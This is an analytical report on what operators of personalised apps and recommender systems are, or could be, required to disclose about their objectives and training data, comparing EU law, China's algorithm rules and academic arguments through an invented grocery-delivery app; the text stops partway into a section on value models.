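# Disclosure rules for adaptive environments: what operators should reveal about objectives and training data

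## What adaptive environments change, and why disclosure is proposed

An adaptive environment is a digital or physical setting whose software changes the options people have, or how it presents them, for each person or over time. Examples include online shops, news feeds, ride-hailing apps and fitness trackers. The operator is the firm or body that runs the setting and sets its goals. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that operators disclose what their software is designed to increase and which records it was trained on. These proposals arise from different concerns, and no single bill combines them.

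### A cafeteria for each visitor

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein describe an invented character, Carolyn, who runs the food service for a city's schools. She keeps every menu the same but varies the display between schools, changing whether desserts come first or last and whether French fries or carrot sticks sit at eye level. In the story, consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent, though this figure is an illustration and not a measurement. Thaler and Sunstein call anyone who organises the context in which other people decide a choice architect, and they call the context itself the choice architecture. A nudge is any feature of that context that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is therefore a nudge, while banning junk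 food is not. Defaults, the options people get by doing nothing, can have large effects because many people keep them even when the stakes are high.

Carolyn's friends suggest five goals for the layout: the children's overall good, a random order, whatever the children would pick on their own, the largest bribes from suppliers, and profit. Carrots at eye level could result from any of them, so a child in the queue cannot tell from the shelf which goal was chosen.

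In *Invisible Influence*, a conference paper from January 2019, the philosopher Daniel Susser asks what follows if a cafeteria is arranged differently for every person who walks in. This would be hard to do in a physical cafeteria, but websites and apps do it routinely. It also removes a check that Carolyn's cafeterias had, where a parent could visit another school and compare. When each visitor gets a personal layout, nobody sees anyone else's, and today's may be gone tomorrow. Publishing the layouts would be pointless because there are millions of them. The software's goal, the records it was trained on and the kinds of facts it uses vary much less between visitors, which is a simple reason to ask operators to disclose those instead, though Susser does not put it this way.

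The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) had already named this sort of influence in *‘Hypernudge’*. A hypernudge is a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. Neither compels the driver to do anything, but the hump affects all vehicles alike, including ambulances, and does not change once built. Google Maps is a hypernudge because, when a driver ignores a suggested turn, it recalculates the route from the car's new position using live traffic data.

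Adaptive environments use data in three ways. The software adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to that person's behaviour and surroundings. The operator also receives the data and can store them and use them for other purposes. Trends across the whole population then influence what each individual sees next. One change at Facebook can reach millions of users at once, whereas a speed hump slows one or two vehicles at a time.

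Yeung kept Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which excludes banning options or significantly changing prices. Operators of adaptive environments can also withhold options and change prices, so "hypernudge" describes only some of what they can do.

### The levers

An operator's software can vary which options a person gets, their order, their prices, which one is the default, when the person sees them, and the words or pictures that describe them. A person's option set consists of the options available to them at a given moment, with their prices and defaults.

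A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items to show a person. Yeung's examples are search engines and Facebook's News Feed. Someone searching the web can open any of several hundred thousand results but in practice visits only those on the first page or two. According to a 2015 press account that Yeung cites, the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at about 300. When people look at only about a fifth of the available posts, the ranking largely determines which ones they see.

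Other adaptive environments also change defaults and prices. *The Taking Economy* (Calo and Rosenblat, 2017), a law review article about Uber and similar firms, describes a rider app that seemed to preselect the cheaper shared ride for some people and the more expensive private ride for others. The app labelled some services "popular", and Uber may at times have hidden a service by showing no available drivers. Two riders standing side by side in Miami requested the same trip to the airport in the same minute and got quotes of $12.31 and $16.98.

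Calo and Rosenblat caution that some of this evidence is anecdotal. In the Miami case, the two phones had placed their owners at slightly different addresses, which may have produced different routes. "Ultimately we do not know," they write. Nobody outside the company could tell whether a pricing policy or a glitch was responsible.

### An invented delivery app

When a customer of a hypothetical grocery-delivery app goes to the checkout, the software chooses which delivery slots to offer, what to substitute for out-of-stock products, which options to select by default, and which discounts to give. Each customer may see a different screen.

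| Lever | What one customer might meet in the invented app |
|---|---|
| Which options exist | Six of the twenty free delivery slots |
| Order | The slot that would fill a half-empty van comes first |
| Default | The box "accept a similar product" already has a tick |
| Price | Delivery costs £4, while a neighbour pays £1 |
| Timing | A discount appears just as the customer is about to leave |
| Wording | One slot carries the label "popular near you" |

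The objective is the quantity that the operator builds or trains the software to increase. In this example it is profit per order, though real operators often combine several predictions into one score. If the operator chose reported satisfaction instead, the software would be less likely to withhold a convenient slot, and the same customer would see a different screen.

Training data are the records from which the software learned. Here they are two years of past orders: which slots each customer saw, which one they picked, which substitutes they kept or sent back, and which discounts came before a purchase. Live inputs are the data about the person and the situation that the software uses when it acts, such as this customer's address and basket, the hour, and the space left in the vans. A live input can later become training data, as tonight's basket does when the operator next retrains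 the software on it.

The difference affects what people need to ask the operator. A customer who ordered oat milk and received soya wants to know about live inputs. Someone who suspects that the app serves villages badly has to ask about training data as well. If the operator used to offer villages only late slots, its records will show villagers choosing late slots, and the software may learn that villagers like them. The operator could truthfully say "we maximise profit per order" without revealing any of this.

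### Two cases: Uber's map and Garmin's advice

Uber raises prices where demand is high, a practice it calls surge pricing. Its app for drivers used to show a map coloured by demand, with the exact surge premium in each area. Calo and Rosenblat report that in October 2015 Uber removed the premiums but kept the colours. Drivers still had a reason to head for the red areas, but had no precise figure or guarantee for what they would earn there. Susser interprets this as Uber accustoming drivers to one choice architecture, then changing it so that their old habits worked for the company. Changing the map over time was enough to do this, as nothing in the account suggests that different drivers saw different maps.

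The map has since changed again. In *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, an undated notice about pricing in California, Uber said the map would show a dollar amount. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, darker areas now mean larger surge earnings, and each trip offer shows the surge or a fare that includes it. Uber also says it may test "functionality and pricing in ways not described on this site".

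Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) told American drivers that they would see the estimated fare and the destination before accepting a trip, and that the company would no longer post set rates for time and distance. Fares can depend on "several factors", including demand at the destination. Although drivers get more information about each offer, they know less about how its fare is calculated.

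In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023. Passenger fares and driver pay then began to vary independently from trip to trip, based on factors that Uber only partly discloses. Uber's mean cut stayed at 25 percent, as the company had said, but this accurate average concealed a rise in the median cut to 29 percent. It also concealed that Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and that its share was largest on the highest fares, where drivers earned less per minute.

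Binns and colleagues also tested whether past experience still helped drivers predict a trip's pay, by training statistical models on more than 60 facts about each trip. A model trained on 2021 trips accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average for every trip. Models trained on 2016 and 2017 trips still did fairly well on 2023, however, and 2023 trips predicted 2024 well, so drivers may be able to relearn the market. Hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusting for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. The drivers were volunteers, and Binns and colleagues do not attribute the fall to dynamic pricing alone, because demand and the size of the workforce may have shifted too.

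Susser's other commercial case concerns Garmin Connect, the app that accompanies Garmin's fitness trackers. When a user had walked less than usual, the app showed a graph of the decline alongside suggestions for ten healthy work habits. One was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, disguised as health advice. Unlike Uber's drivers, who mostly lacked a number, Garmin's users had their numbers but did not know the purpose of the advice. A plain statement of the objective would have told them.

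### Susser's argument

The argument for openness that Susser builds on these cases runs as follows.

1. People make most decisions quickly, by mental shortcut, and so lean on cues in their surroundings.
2. Software now arranges many of those surroundings and tailors them to the individual, using data about that person's preferences and vulnerabilities.
3. People stop noticing tools they have mastered. Someone hammering attends to the nail and not to the hammer (the example is Martin Heidegger's), and designers strive for the same effect in software.
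4. To manipulate someone is to impose a hidden influence on their decision-making. Software that shapes choices unnoticed therefore leaves its users wide open to manipulation.
5. People under hidden influence act for reasons they do not understand and so cannot endorse. They lose autonomy, and often welfare as well, since people left to themselves usually look after their own interests. In politics the loss extends to democracy.
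6. Operators hold power over people who are vulnerable to their choices, and such power brings a duty to protect those people's interests.
7. Operators also have competing interests and are hard to catch, and their teams are so large that perhaps nobody feels responsible. Users have little reason to trust them without strict controls.

Susser then makes three demands. Designers should sometimes sacrifice a seamless experience to show users how the interface is influencing them. Firms should fully disclose that they use adaptive systems, what outcomes they intend, and how the systems produce those outcomes. Operators should also have a strict duty of care to build systems that advance users' interests "beyond any doubt".

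Susser asks for disclosure of purpose and mechanism, and does not single out training data. A thorough account of mechanism might include training data, but the argument for disclosing it specifically has to come from other work. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* offers one, arguing that the feedback learning systems commonly use to update can steer people away from what benefits them. If that is right, an operator who discloses only a harmless purpose has left out a possible source of harm.

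Yeung drafted an example of a sign for the cafeteria entrance that is open about both purpose and mechanism. It explains that many patrons want to eat healthily but find it difficult, so the healthier items are in more prominent places, where customers are more likely to choose them. Yeung expects the sign to weaken the nudge. The delivery app's equivalent might read, "We choose which slots to show you, and in what order, to raise our profit on your order." Disclosing the training data, which is two years of other customers' orders, would take another sentence.

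The argument is weakest where it moves from tools that people do not notice to influence that someone hides. A hammer can go unnoticed without manipulating anyone, and Uber's drivers were looking straight at the map. The definition of manipulation comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2018). Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) describes online manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. That wording excludes the hammer, but it also makes manipulation harder to prove, because someone has to show that the operator targeted a weakness.

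Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, make a related objection to that second paper. They argue that whether manipulative technology actually reduces people's autonomy is an empirical question that requires tests. This seems right, and it counts against any law that assumes the harm. It weakens the case for disclosure less, since outsiders can hardly design the tests without knowing what the operator is trying to achieve. Benn and Lazar raise a different objection, that the real problem with automated influence is more a structural crisis of legitimacy in how power operates than a wrong done in each encounter between a system and a user. On their view, notifying each customer would leave much of the problem unaddressed, and disclosure to the public or to a regulator would be better justified.

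### If every layout influences someone

An obvious reply, from Thaler and Sunstein, is that no design is neutral. A school cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, and the placement will affect what children eat. Even a random order, if it differs from school to school, leaves children at some schools with less healthy diets than others. The delivery app also has to list its slots in some order, which raises the question of why its operator should owe anyone an explanation that a corner shop does not.

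Even if some influence is unavoidable, the operator still chooses its direction, just as Carolyn must choose among her five goals. The reply therefore rebuts only the demand that operators stop influencing people, which Susser does not make. A customer has an obvious interest in knowing whether a delivery slot is listed first for the customer's convenience or to fill a half-empty van. The comparison with the corner shop also fails in two respects. First, the shop's customers all see the same shelves. Second, Thaler and Sunstein defend only influence that is easy to avoid and leaves options and incentives largely alone, whereas the delivery app varies fees and withholds slots, and customers cannot avoid a restriction on slots they never see.

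Because no design is neutral, it is also harder for operators to defend their software as merely giving people what they want. Carolyn's third goal is to give the children what they want, and Thaler and Sunstein explain that this is difficult because what the children pick depends on how the food is arranged, so it is unclear what they would pick "on their own". The delivery app's training data have the same defect, because they record choices that customers made from earlier screens the operator had arranged. If the software never showed a customer a Saturday slot, the records contain no sign that the customer wanted one.

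## What the law already requires operators to disclose

The European Union regulates rankings, personal data, artificial intelligence and platform work in separate laws, and each requires operators to explain different things to different people. China has one set of rules for recommendation algorithms, which covers more kinds of software than the EU's ranking rules and expressly requires operators to disclose the software's purpose.

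Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas reviewed the European duties in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the regulation think tank CERRE. They distinguish global explanations, which describe how a system works as a whole, from local ones, which account for one particular output. For the delivery app, "We rank substitutes by price, stock and past orders" would be a global explanation, while a local one would tell a customer why soya replaced tonight's oat milk. Maxwell and Dumas also found that the terms, which do not include "objective", differ from law to law: "main parameters" in platform law, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in data protection law, and "reasons" for individual decisions in what was then a draft law on platform work.

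Suppose the invented app also operates in Ireland, where EU law applies. If the operator sells only its own groceries, the EU's ranking rules mostly do not cover it, because it is a shop. The rules do cover it if independent grocers list their products in the app, because it then also runs an online platform.

### Three rules on ranking

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, applies to online platforms that use recommender systems, except most small firms. According to *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the Act defines a recommender system broadly, as any automated system a platform uses to suggest information, rank it or make some of it more prominent. The definition also covers search results.

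Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in full in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. The platform must explain why it suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most important criteria for those suggestions and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". If the platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the screen where the ranking appears.

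This is a global explanation, addressed to anyone who reads the terms. Article 27 contains nothing about training data. A customer of the grocery marketplace could find out that their past orders count without finding out that the software learned how to use them from two years of other people's orders.

Compliance has been uneven. In their 2024 workshop paper *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, Reviglio and Fabbri looked at Instagram and TikTok. Instagram publishes a "card" for each of its recommender systems, listing the signals that influence it, while TikTok describes its parameters in a help centre. Both platforms' terms and conditions only link to these explanations, and Reviglio and Fabbri think this may breach Article 27. Users could filter out keywords and hashtags but could not adjust the parameters. Most smaller platforms had not begun to comply.

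Terms and conditions are a poor way to inform shoppers, but outsiders can monitor them. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes a public database of more than 790 sets of terms from over 400 services. The Commission's software checks the terms several times a day and highlights changes, so a journalist or competitor could see when a service added "delivery efficiency" to a list of parameters.

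Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, including offering an option that does not rely on profiling and undergoing a yearly outside audit. Regulators can also require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Freshfields reads the data-access powers as wide enough to include training datasets. Regulators can therefore obtain both the objective and the training data from these platforms, even where users cannot. Söderlund (2025), in the doctoral thesis *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, likewise found that the DSA and the EU's data protection and AI laws give individuals limited transparency and oversight bodies a great deal. Söderlund concludes that enforcement depends mainly on how those bodies use this transparency, which depends on their independence and resources. A regional grocery marketplace is far below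 the user threshold, so these additional powers do not apply to it.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects firms that sell through someone else's platform, such as grocers that list their products on a marketplace. Under Article 5, the marketplace must state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and explain why they matter more than other parameters. If sellers can pay for a better position, it must also describe how payment affects the ranking. It need not reveal its algorithms or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people harm consumers by manipulating search results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so anyone drafting a disclosure should check whether it still applies.

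Since May 2022, EU consumer law has also regulated rankings. If a site lets shoppers search among products from several traders, it must tell them the main parameters that determine the order of the results and the relative importance of those parameters. This information must be in a section that shoppers can easily reach from the results page, which makes it more visible than a clause in the terms. The duty applies only to searches, so it covers the list that appears when someone types "oat milk" but probably not the replacement that the app picks unprompted after the oat milk runs out. Consumer law also requires traders to tell shoppers when software has personalised a price, even if they sell only their own stock.

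### Does a "reason" include the objective?

None of these three rules mentions an objective. However, Article 27 requires platforms to give the reasons for a parameter's importance, and it is debatable whether they can do so without naming what they are trying to increase.

Suppose the oat milk a customer ordered is out of stock and the app can propose one of two substitutes. The software predicts a 90 percent chance that the customer will keep another brand of oat milk and a 70 percent chance for a soya drink. The operator earns 20 cents on the oat milk and 50 cents on the soya, so its expected profit is 0.9 × 20 = 18 cents on the oat milk and 0.7 × 50 = 35 cents on the soya. An app that maximises profit therefore proposes the soya, while one that maximises the chance of the customer keeping the product proposes the oat milk. The operator of either app could truthfully write, "Your past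 orders matter a great deal, because they help us predict which products you will keep."

On a narrow reading of Article 27, that sentence is enough. The article covers parameters and criteria, and EU lawmakers have used other words when they wanted a goal disclosed. Data protection law requires "purposes", and the law on platform work requires "the aim of the monitoring". Under Recital 70 of the DSA, which Reviglio and Fabbri quote, users should understand how recommender systems affect the way information is displayed and how they can influence it. That concerns how the system works more than the operator's motives. Freshfields does not discuss objectives, but its account fits the narrow reading. It advises that platforms need not list every parameter or disclose the weights, the numbers that determine how much each parameter counts. It also summarises the duty as explaining why content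 appears and "the relative importance of parameters", which omits the article's word "reasons".

The wide reading rests on the word "reasons". Consumer law and the law on platform work require operators to disclose the relative importance of parameters but not the reasons for it, so lawmakers would have had no cause to include the word in the DSA unless it added something. On this reading, it adds the goal, because a parameter can only be important for some end. The 50-cent margin on soya matters a lot to an operator that maximises profit and not at all to one that maximises kept products. The argument is stronger for learned systems, where often no employee decided that past orders should count for more than price. Training set the influence of each at whatever level best served the objective on the available records, so a complete reason would name both the objective and the training data.

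The weakness of the wide reading is that a platform can give a true reason without giving its ultimate one. It could say it uses a criterion "because it helps us predict what you will keep", and Article 27 does not specify how far back the explanation must go. The narrow reading still limits concealment. If margin is among the most important criteria, the operator has to list it under either reading, and a customer who sees "our profit on the product" in the list can guess the goal behind it. The two readings differ when a criterion could serve several goals. A video platform that lists watch time might be pursuing its users' enjoyment or its advertising revenue, and only the wide reading would require it to say which.

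The wide reading fits the text better because it leaves no word redundant. Practice looks closer to the narrow reading, because the explanations that Reviglio and Fabbri found at Instagram and TikTok were lists of signals. An operator that wants to be safe under both readings can add one sentence: "We give these factors the importance that we expect will bring us the most profit per order."

### Personal data and the right to an explanation

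The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether the app is a shop or a marketplace, because it governs the use of personal data. Operators must state their purposes for using personal data when they collect it from the person (Article 13), when they obtain it elsewhere (Article 14), and whenever the person asks (Article 15).

A stated purpose can be much vaguer than an objective. "To personalise your shopping", for example, is compatible with maximising profit, sales or satisfaction. The GDPR comes closer to requiring disclosure of the objective when an operator relies on its own "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using the data, because the operator must then name those interests in its notice. An operator that wants to raise its profit on each order could honestly say so, but it would probably prefer to write "improving our service".

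Operators must disclose more about decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These decisions may involve profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The operator must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decision's significance and expected consequences for the person.

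The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it considered that the firm had already told CK enough.

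There was reason to doubt that what it had told her was true. The information CK received indicated very good credit, whereas the actual assessment had led to her refusal. CK asked a second Austrian court to enforce the 2019 ruling. To determine what the firm had to do to comply, that court appointed an expert, who proposed that the firm should hand over:

- the personal data it had used about CK;
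- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list as the standard, but it held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not use them. However complex the process, the person has to be able to understand which of their data the software used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. The firm also had to explain the difference between the result it had reported to her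 and the one it had actually used.

For the delivery app, an explanation of that kind might read, "If you lived two streets nearer the depot, we would have offered you the 6 p.m. slot." This explains well how the live inputs affected one decision, but it reveals neither the objective nor the training data, and the judgment does not clearly require the operator to disclose either. The GDPR guidelines that the Court cited call for "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision, and the "or" allows an operator to give the criteria without the rationale.

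The Court was firmer on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. An operator that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body, not the operator, then weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure would apply to training data about other customers.

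The decisions most adaptive environments make are probably not serious enough to meet the threshold in Article 22. The questions before the Court were based on the premise that refusing CK a €10 contract was serious enough. Proposing soya milk in place of oat milk surely is not. Removing a delivery slot normally wouldn't be either, though it might be if the app left a housebound customer with no slots. Below the threshold, the customer gets the purposes of the processing and a copy of their own data, but has no clear right to an explanation of the logic.

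In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million under Articles 13 and 22 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, also lists insufficient information on profiling among the infringements. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), 171 French drivers had complained, and the authority examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Uber said it would appeal. Because the case concerned people losing their income, it offers little help to a shopper who has lost a slot.

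### The AI Act's bans and labels

Neither of the two relevant articles of the EU's AI Act requires operators to disclose a system's objectives. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to decide, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with a similar condition of harm. An operator whose software breaches either ban must stop the prohibited use, and publishing a notice does not make it lawful. Article 5 requires no disclosure from operators whose software falls under neither ban.

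That is close to the manipulation Susser objects to, but the legal threshold is much higher. It would be hard to argue that Garmin's disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme causes significant harm.

Article 50 requires disclosure in a few specific cases: when people are dealing with an AI system, when an image or recording is artificial, and when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13 2024*, gives chatbots as an example of the first case. If the delivery app answers complaints through a chatbot, the customer must be told. Article 50 does not cover the software that chose the slots, because the customer does not interact with it in that sense. Amendments in 2026 added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images to Article 5, but did not add a duty to disclose objectives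 to either article.

Lawmakers nearly imposed much heavier documentation duties on social media recommender systems. Reviglio and Fabbri recount that the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act put these systems on the list of high-risk AI, which carries those duties, but the final version removed them. They think this contradicts the DSA, which treats the design of the same systems as a possible source of risk to elections, children and mental health. The AI Act does require summaries of training data, but only from the makers of general-purpose models, so the requirement doesn't cover a grocery firm's slot-picking software.

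### What platform workers must learn

The EU's most detailed disclosure duties benefit workers. The 2024 Platform Work Directive (available on EUR-Lex) covers firms that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work through an app or website. It protects self-employed people as well as employees, so it would cover the delivery app's couriers if the operator assigns them work this way.

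Under Article 9 the platform must give workers a written document about its automated systems, no later than their first working day, and again before any change that affects working conditions or the organisation of work. For systems that make or support decisions, the document has to cover:

- the kinds of decision involved;
- the categories of data and the main parameters;
- the relative importance of those parameters, including how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the result;
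- the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment.

Workers receive a concise version of the disclosure and can request a comprehensive one. Their representatives receive the comprehensive version before the platform starts using a system, and authorities receive it whenever they ask. Article 11 also entitles a worker to a local explanation, spoken or written, of any automated decision from a contact person with the authority to discuss it. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. The Article 11 rights do not extend to people who count as business users under the Platform-to-Business Regulation.

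The directive's definition of an automated decision includes the pricing of individual assignments. A firm that told its European drivers only that fares depend on "several factors", as Uber told American drivers, would therefore not disclose enough. Nor would one that listed "reliability" as a parameter without explaining it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 Bologna ruling against Deliveroo, whose system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. Article 9 requires platforms to explain how behaviour influences decisions, so it would have given riders grounds to demand that information without a lawsuit.

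The platform must state the aim of automated monitoring, such as tracking a courier's speed. For automated decisions, such as which courier gets which order, it must state the parameters and their importance, but not the aim or the reasons for that importance. A courier could thus learn why the app measures speed without learning whether it assigns orders to cut costs or to spread the work fairly. The platform also does not have to disclose training data, except to the extent that they overlap with the "categories of data" the system takes into account.

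The larger difficulty is that most EU countries have not yet put the directive into effect. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, that all but four had missed the date. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, without Lithuania.

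Haász adds that about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that Germany's upper house had asked the government for a bill on 25 September. On the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

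An EU directive does not by itself bind private firms. Until Ireland passes its own law, a courier in Dublin cannot enforce Article 9 against the app's operator and must rely on the GDPR instead.

### China's requirement to publish the purpose

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, which four government agencies issued jointly, took effect in March 2022. They apply to services that use algorithms to generate content, push personalised items, rank and select items, filter search results, or schedule and make decisions. The last category is much wider than anything in Article 27 because it covers software that allocates delivery slots or dispatches couriers, whether or not the operator owns the goods being delivered.

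Article 16 requires providers to tell users conspicuously that they are using such algorithms. Providers must also publish, in an appropriate way, the algorithms' basic principles, purpose and intent, and main operating mechanisms, but the article does not list training data. Because purpose is listed separately, a provider cannot argue, as a platform can under the DSA, that listing its parameters is enough.

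Article 16 does not, however, define purpose or require providers to state it as a measurable quantity, so "to help users find products they like" could pass even if the software maximises profit. Other articles go beyond disclosure. One prohibits providers from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or other terms based on consumers' preferences and habits. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the authorities, so officials can compare the registered statement with what the provider publishes.

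Users also gain some control over the inferences a service makes about them. Reviglio and Fabbri report that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, shows people the tags it has assigned them, such as "food delicacies" and its subcategory "traditional snacks". Users can select or deselect tags and set how much each counts. In effect, they can see and adjust some of the weights that Freshfields believes European platforms are allowed to keep secret.

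The provisions have since had their main effect through enforcement. In November 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, opened a campaign on platform algorithms that targeted personalised price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers, among other things.

### Four changes to the delivery app

Suppose that in one week the operator reorders the substitutes it proposes, stops showing some customers the Saturday slot, ticks the box "accept a similar product" in advance, and offers a discount based on each customer's past orders. The table shows how the rules apply to each change. Entries marked "arguable", "probable" or "doubtful" are judgements about wording that could go the other way.

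| Rule, and who receives the information | Ranking substitutes | Removing a slot | Changing a default | Personalising a discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 27: users of a marketplace | Yes: main parameters and reasons | Arguable: the software selects which slots to display | No | Partly: which discounts appear, not their size |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation: grocers on a marketplace | Yes: main parameters and reasons | No | No | No |
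| Consumer law: shoppers | Only for searches on a marketplace | No | No | Yes: the fact that software personalised the price |
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15: the person whose data the app uses | Purposes and own data | Purposes and own data; the logic only if the effect is significant | Purposes and own data, if personal data set the default | Purposes and own data; the logic only if the effect is significant |
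| AI Act Articles 5 and 50 | No | No | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive, once in national law: couriers | No | Yes, if it changes how the app assigns their work | No | No, unless it affects their pay |
| China's Article 16, for an app in China: users | Yes, including purpose | Probably, including purpose | Doubtful | Yes, including purpose |

The changed default is the least covered by disclosure rules. An operator that ticks the box for everyone uses no personal data to do so, and none of the EU rules in the table requires it to tell anyone why, even though defaults are among the most powerful ways an operator can influence customers. The removed slot is the next least covered. An operator that sells its own stock does not have to explain the removal to the customer beyond the general purposes in a privacy notice, unless the loss is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Customers are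 also unlikely to ask about a slot they never saw. If the same change alters the couriers' shifts, the directive would require the operator to inform them beforehand, so couriers could know more about the missing Saturday slot than the customers who wanted it.

Lawmakers have given more attention to ranking and discounts, but even there the customer in Ireland may learn only the criteria, or only that personalisation took place, and not the objective. The disclosure rules for training data are weaker still. If the app learned from years when villages were offered only late slots, none of the rules in the table would entitle a villager to find that out.

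## How to state what the system optimises

EU ranking law does not mention objectives, and China requires operators to publish a purpose but does not define the word. Anyone drafting a disclosure therefore has to decide what kind of statement counts. The operator of a delivery app could truthfully say "we want to earn more from each order", "we judge our substitutions team on refund requests" and "we subtract five times the chance of regret from our expected margin", and a customer would learn something different from each.

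### Four meanings of "objective"

A business goal is what the firm wants the software to achieve. The delivery app's operator wants profit, and could disclose this in one sentence that anyone can understand and that rarely goes out of date. But almost every commercial operator could publish the same sentence, so it wouldn't help anyone compare two apps or notice that one had changed.

Firms also judge the people who build the software by particular numbers. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 specialists convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes a common method called objectives and key results. A team sets a goal and a few measurable results to reach over one or more quarters, and pay may depend on reaching them. The app's substitutions team might have to raise profit per order by 3 percent while keeping refund requests below 2 percent of orders.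 A disclosure would name these metrics and explain how the firm calculates them. Outsiders would then know which results the firm rewards, but not how the team achieves them. The team could reduce refund requests by proposing better substitutes or by hiding the refund button.

The formula or reward is what engineers write into the software or use to train it. To disclose it, the operator publishes the formula, or the rules it uses to score the past examples the software learns from. This is far more specific than a business goal, but it covers only part of the process. Moehring and colleagues describe four stages in a typical recommender system: the platform removes forbidden items, picks a manageable number of candidates, scores them, and then reorders the results for other reasons, such as variety. A scoring formula governs only the third stage, so if the app drops a rival's brand before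 scoring begins, the formula won't show it.

Finally, what the trained system actually pursues can differ from what anyone intended. Suppose the app learns to predict regret from refund requests. It cannot distinguish a satisfied customer from one who dislikes the substitute but never complains, so in practice it minimises complaints. Something similar may happen on X, formerly Twitter. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study reporting that X's "For You" feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. An operator can disclose this kind of objective only by reporting test results, which will miss whatever nobody thought to test. For example, it could survey customers and compare the regret they report with the regret the app predicted.

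Team metrics and formulas are better starting points for a disclosure law than business goals or tests. The operator has already written them down for its own use, so if its public statement is false, an internal document should contradict it. If the law requires only the business goal, operators will answer with slogans. If it relies only on tests, the disclosure will depend on which tests the operator chooses.

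### The value model

A value model is a formula that combines several predictions about a person into one score, which the software uses for ranking. In its simplest form, it multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

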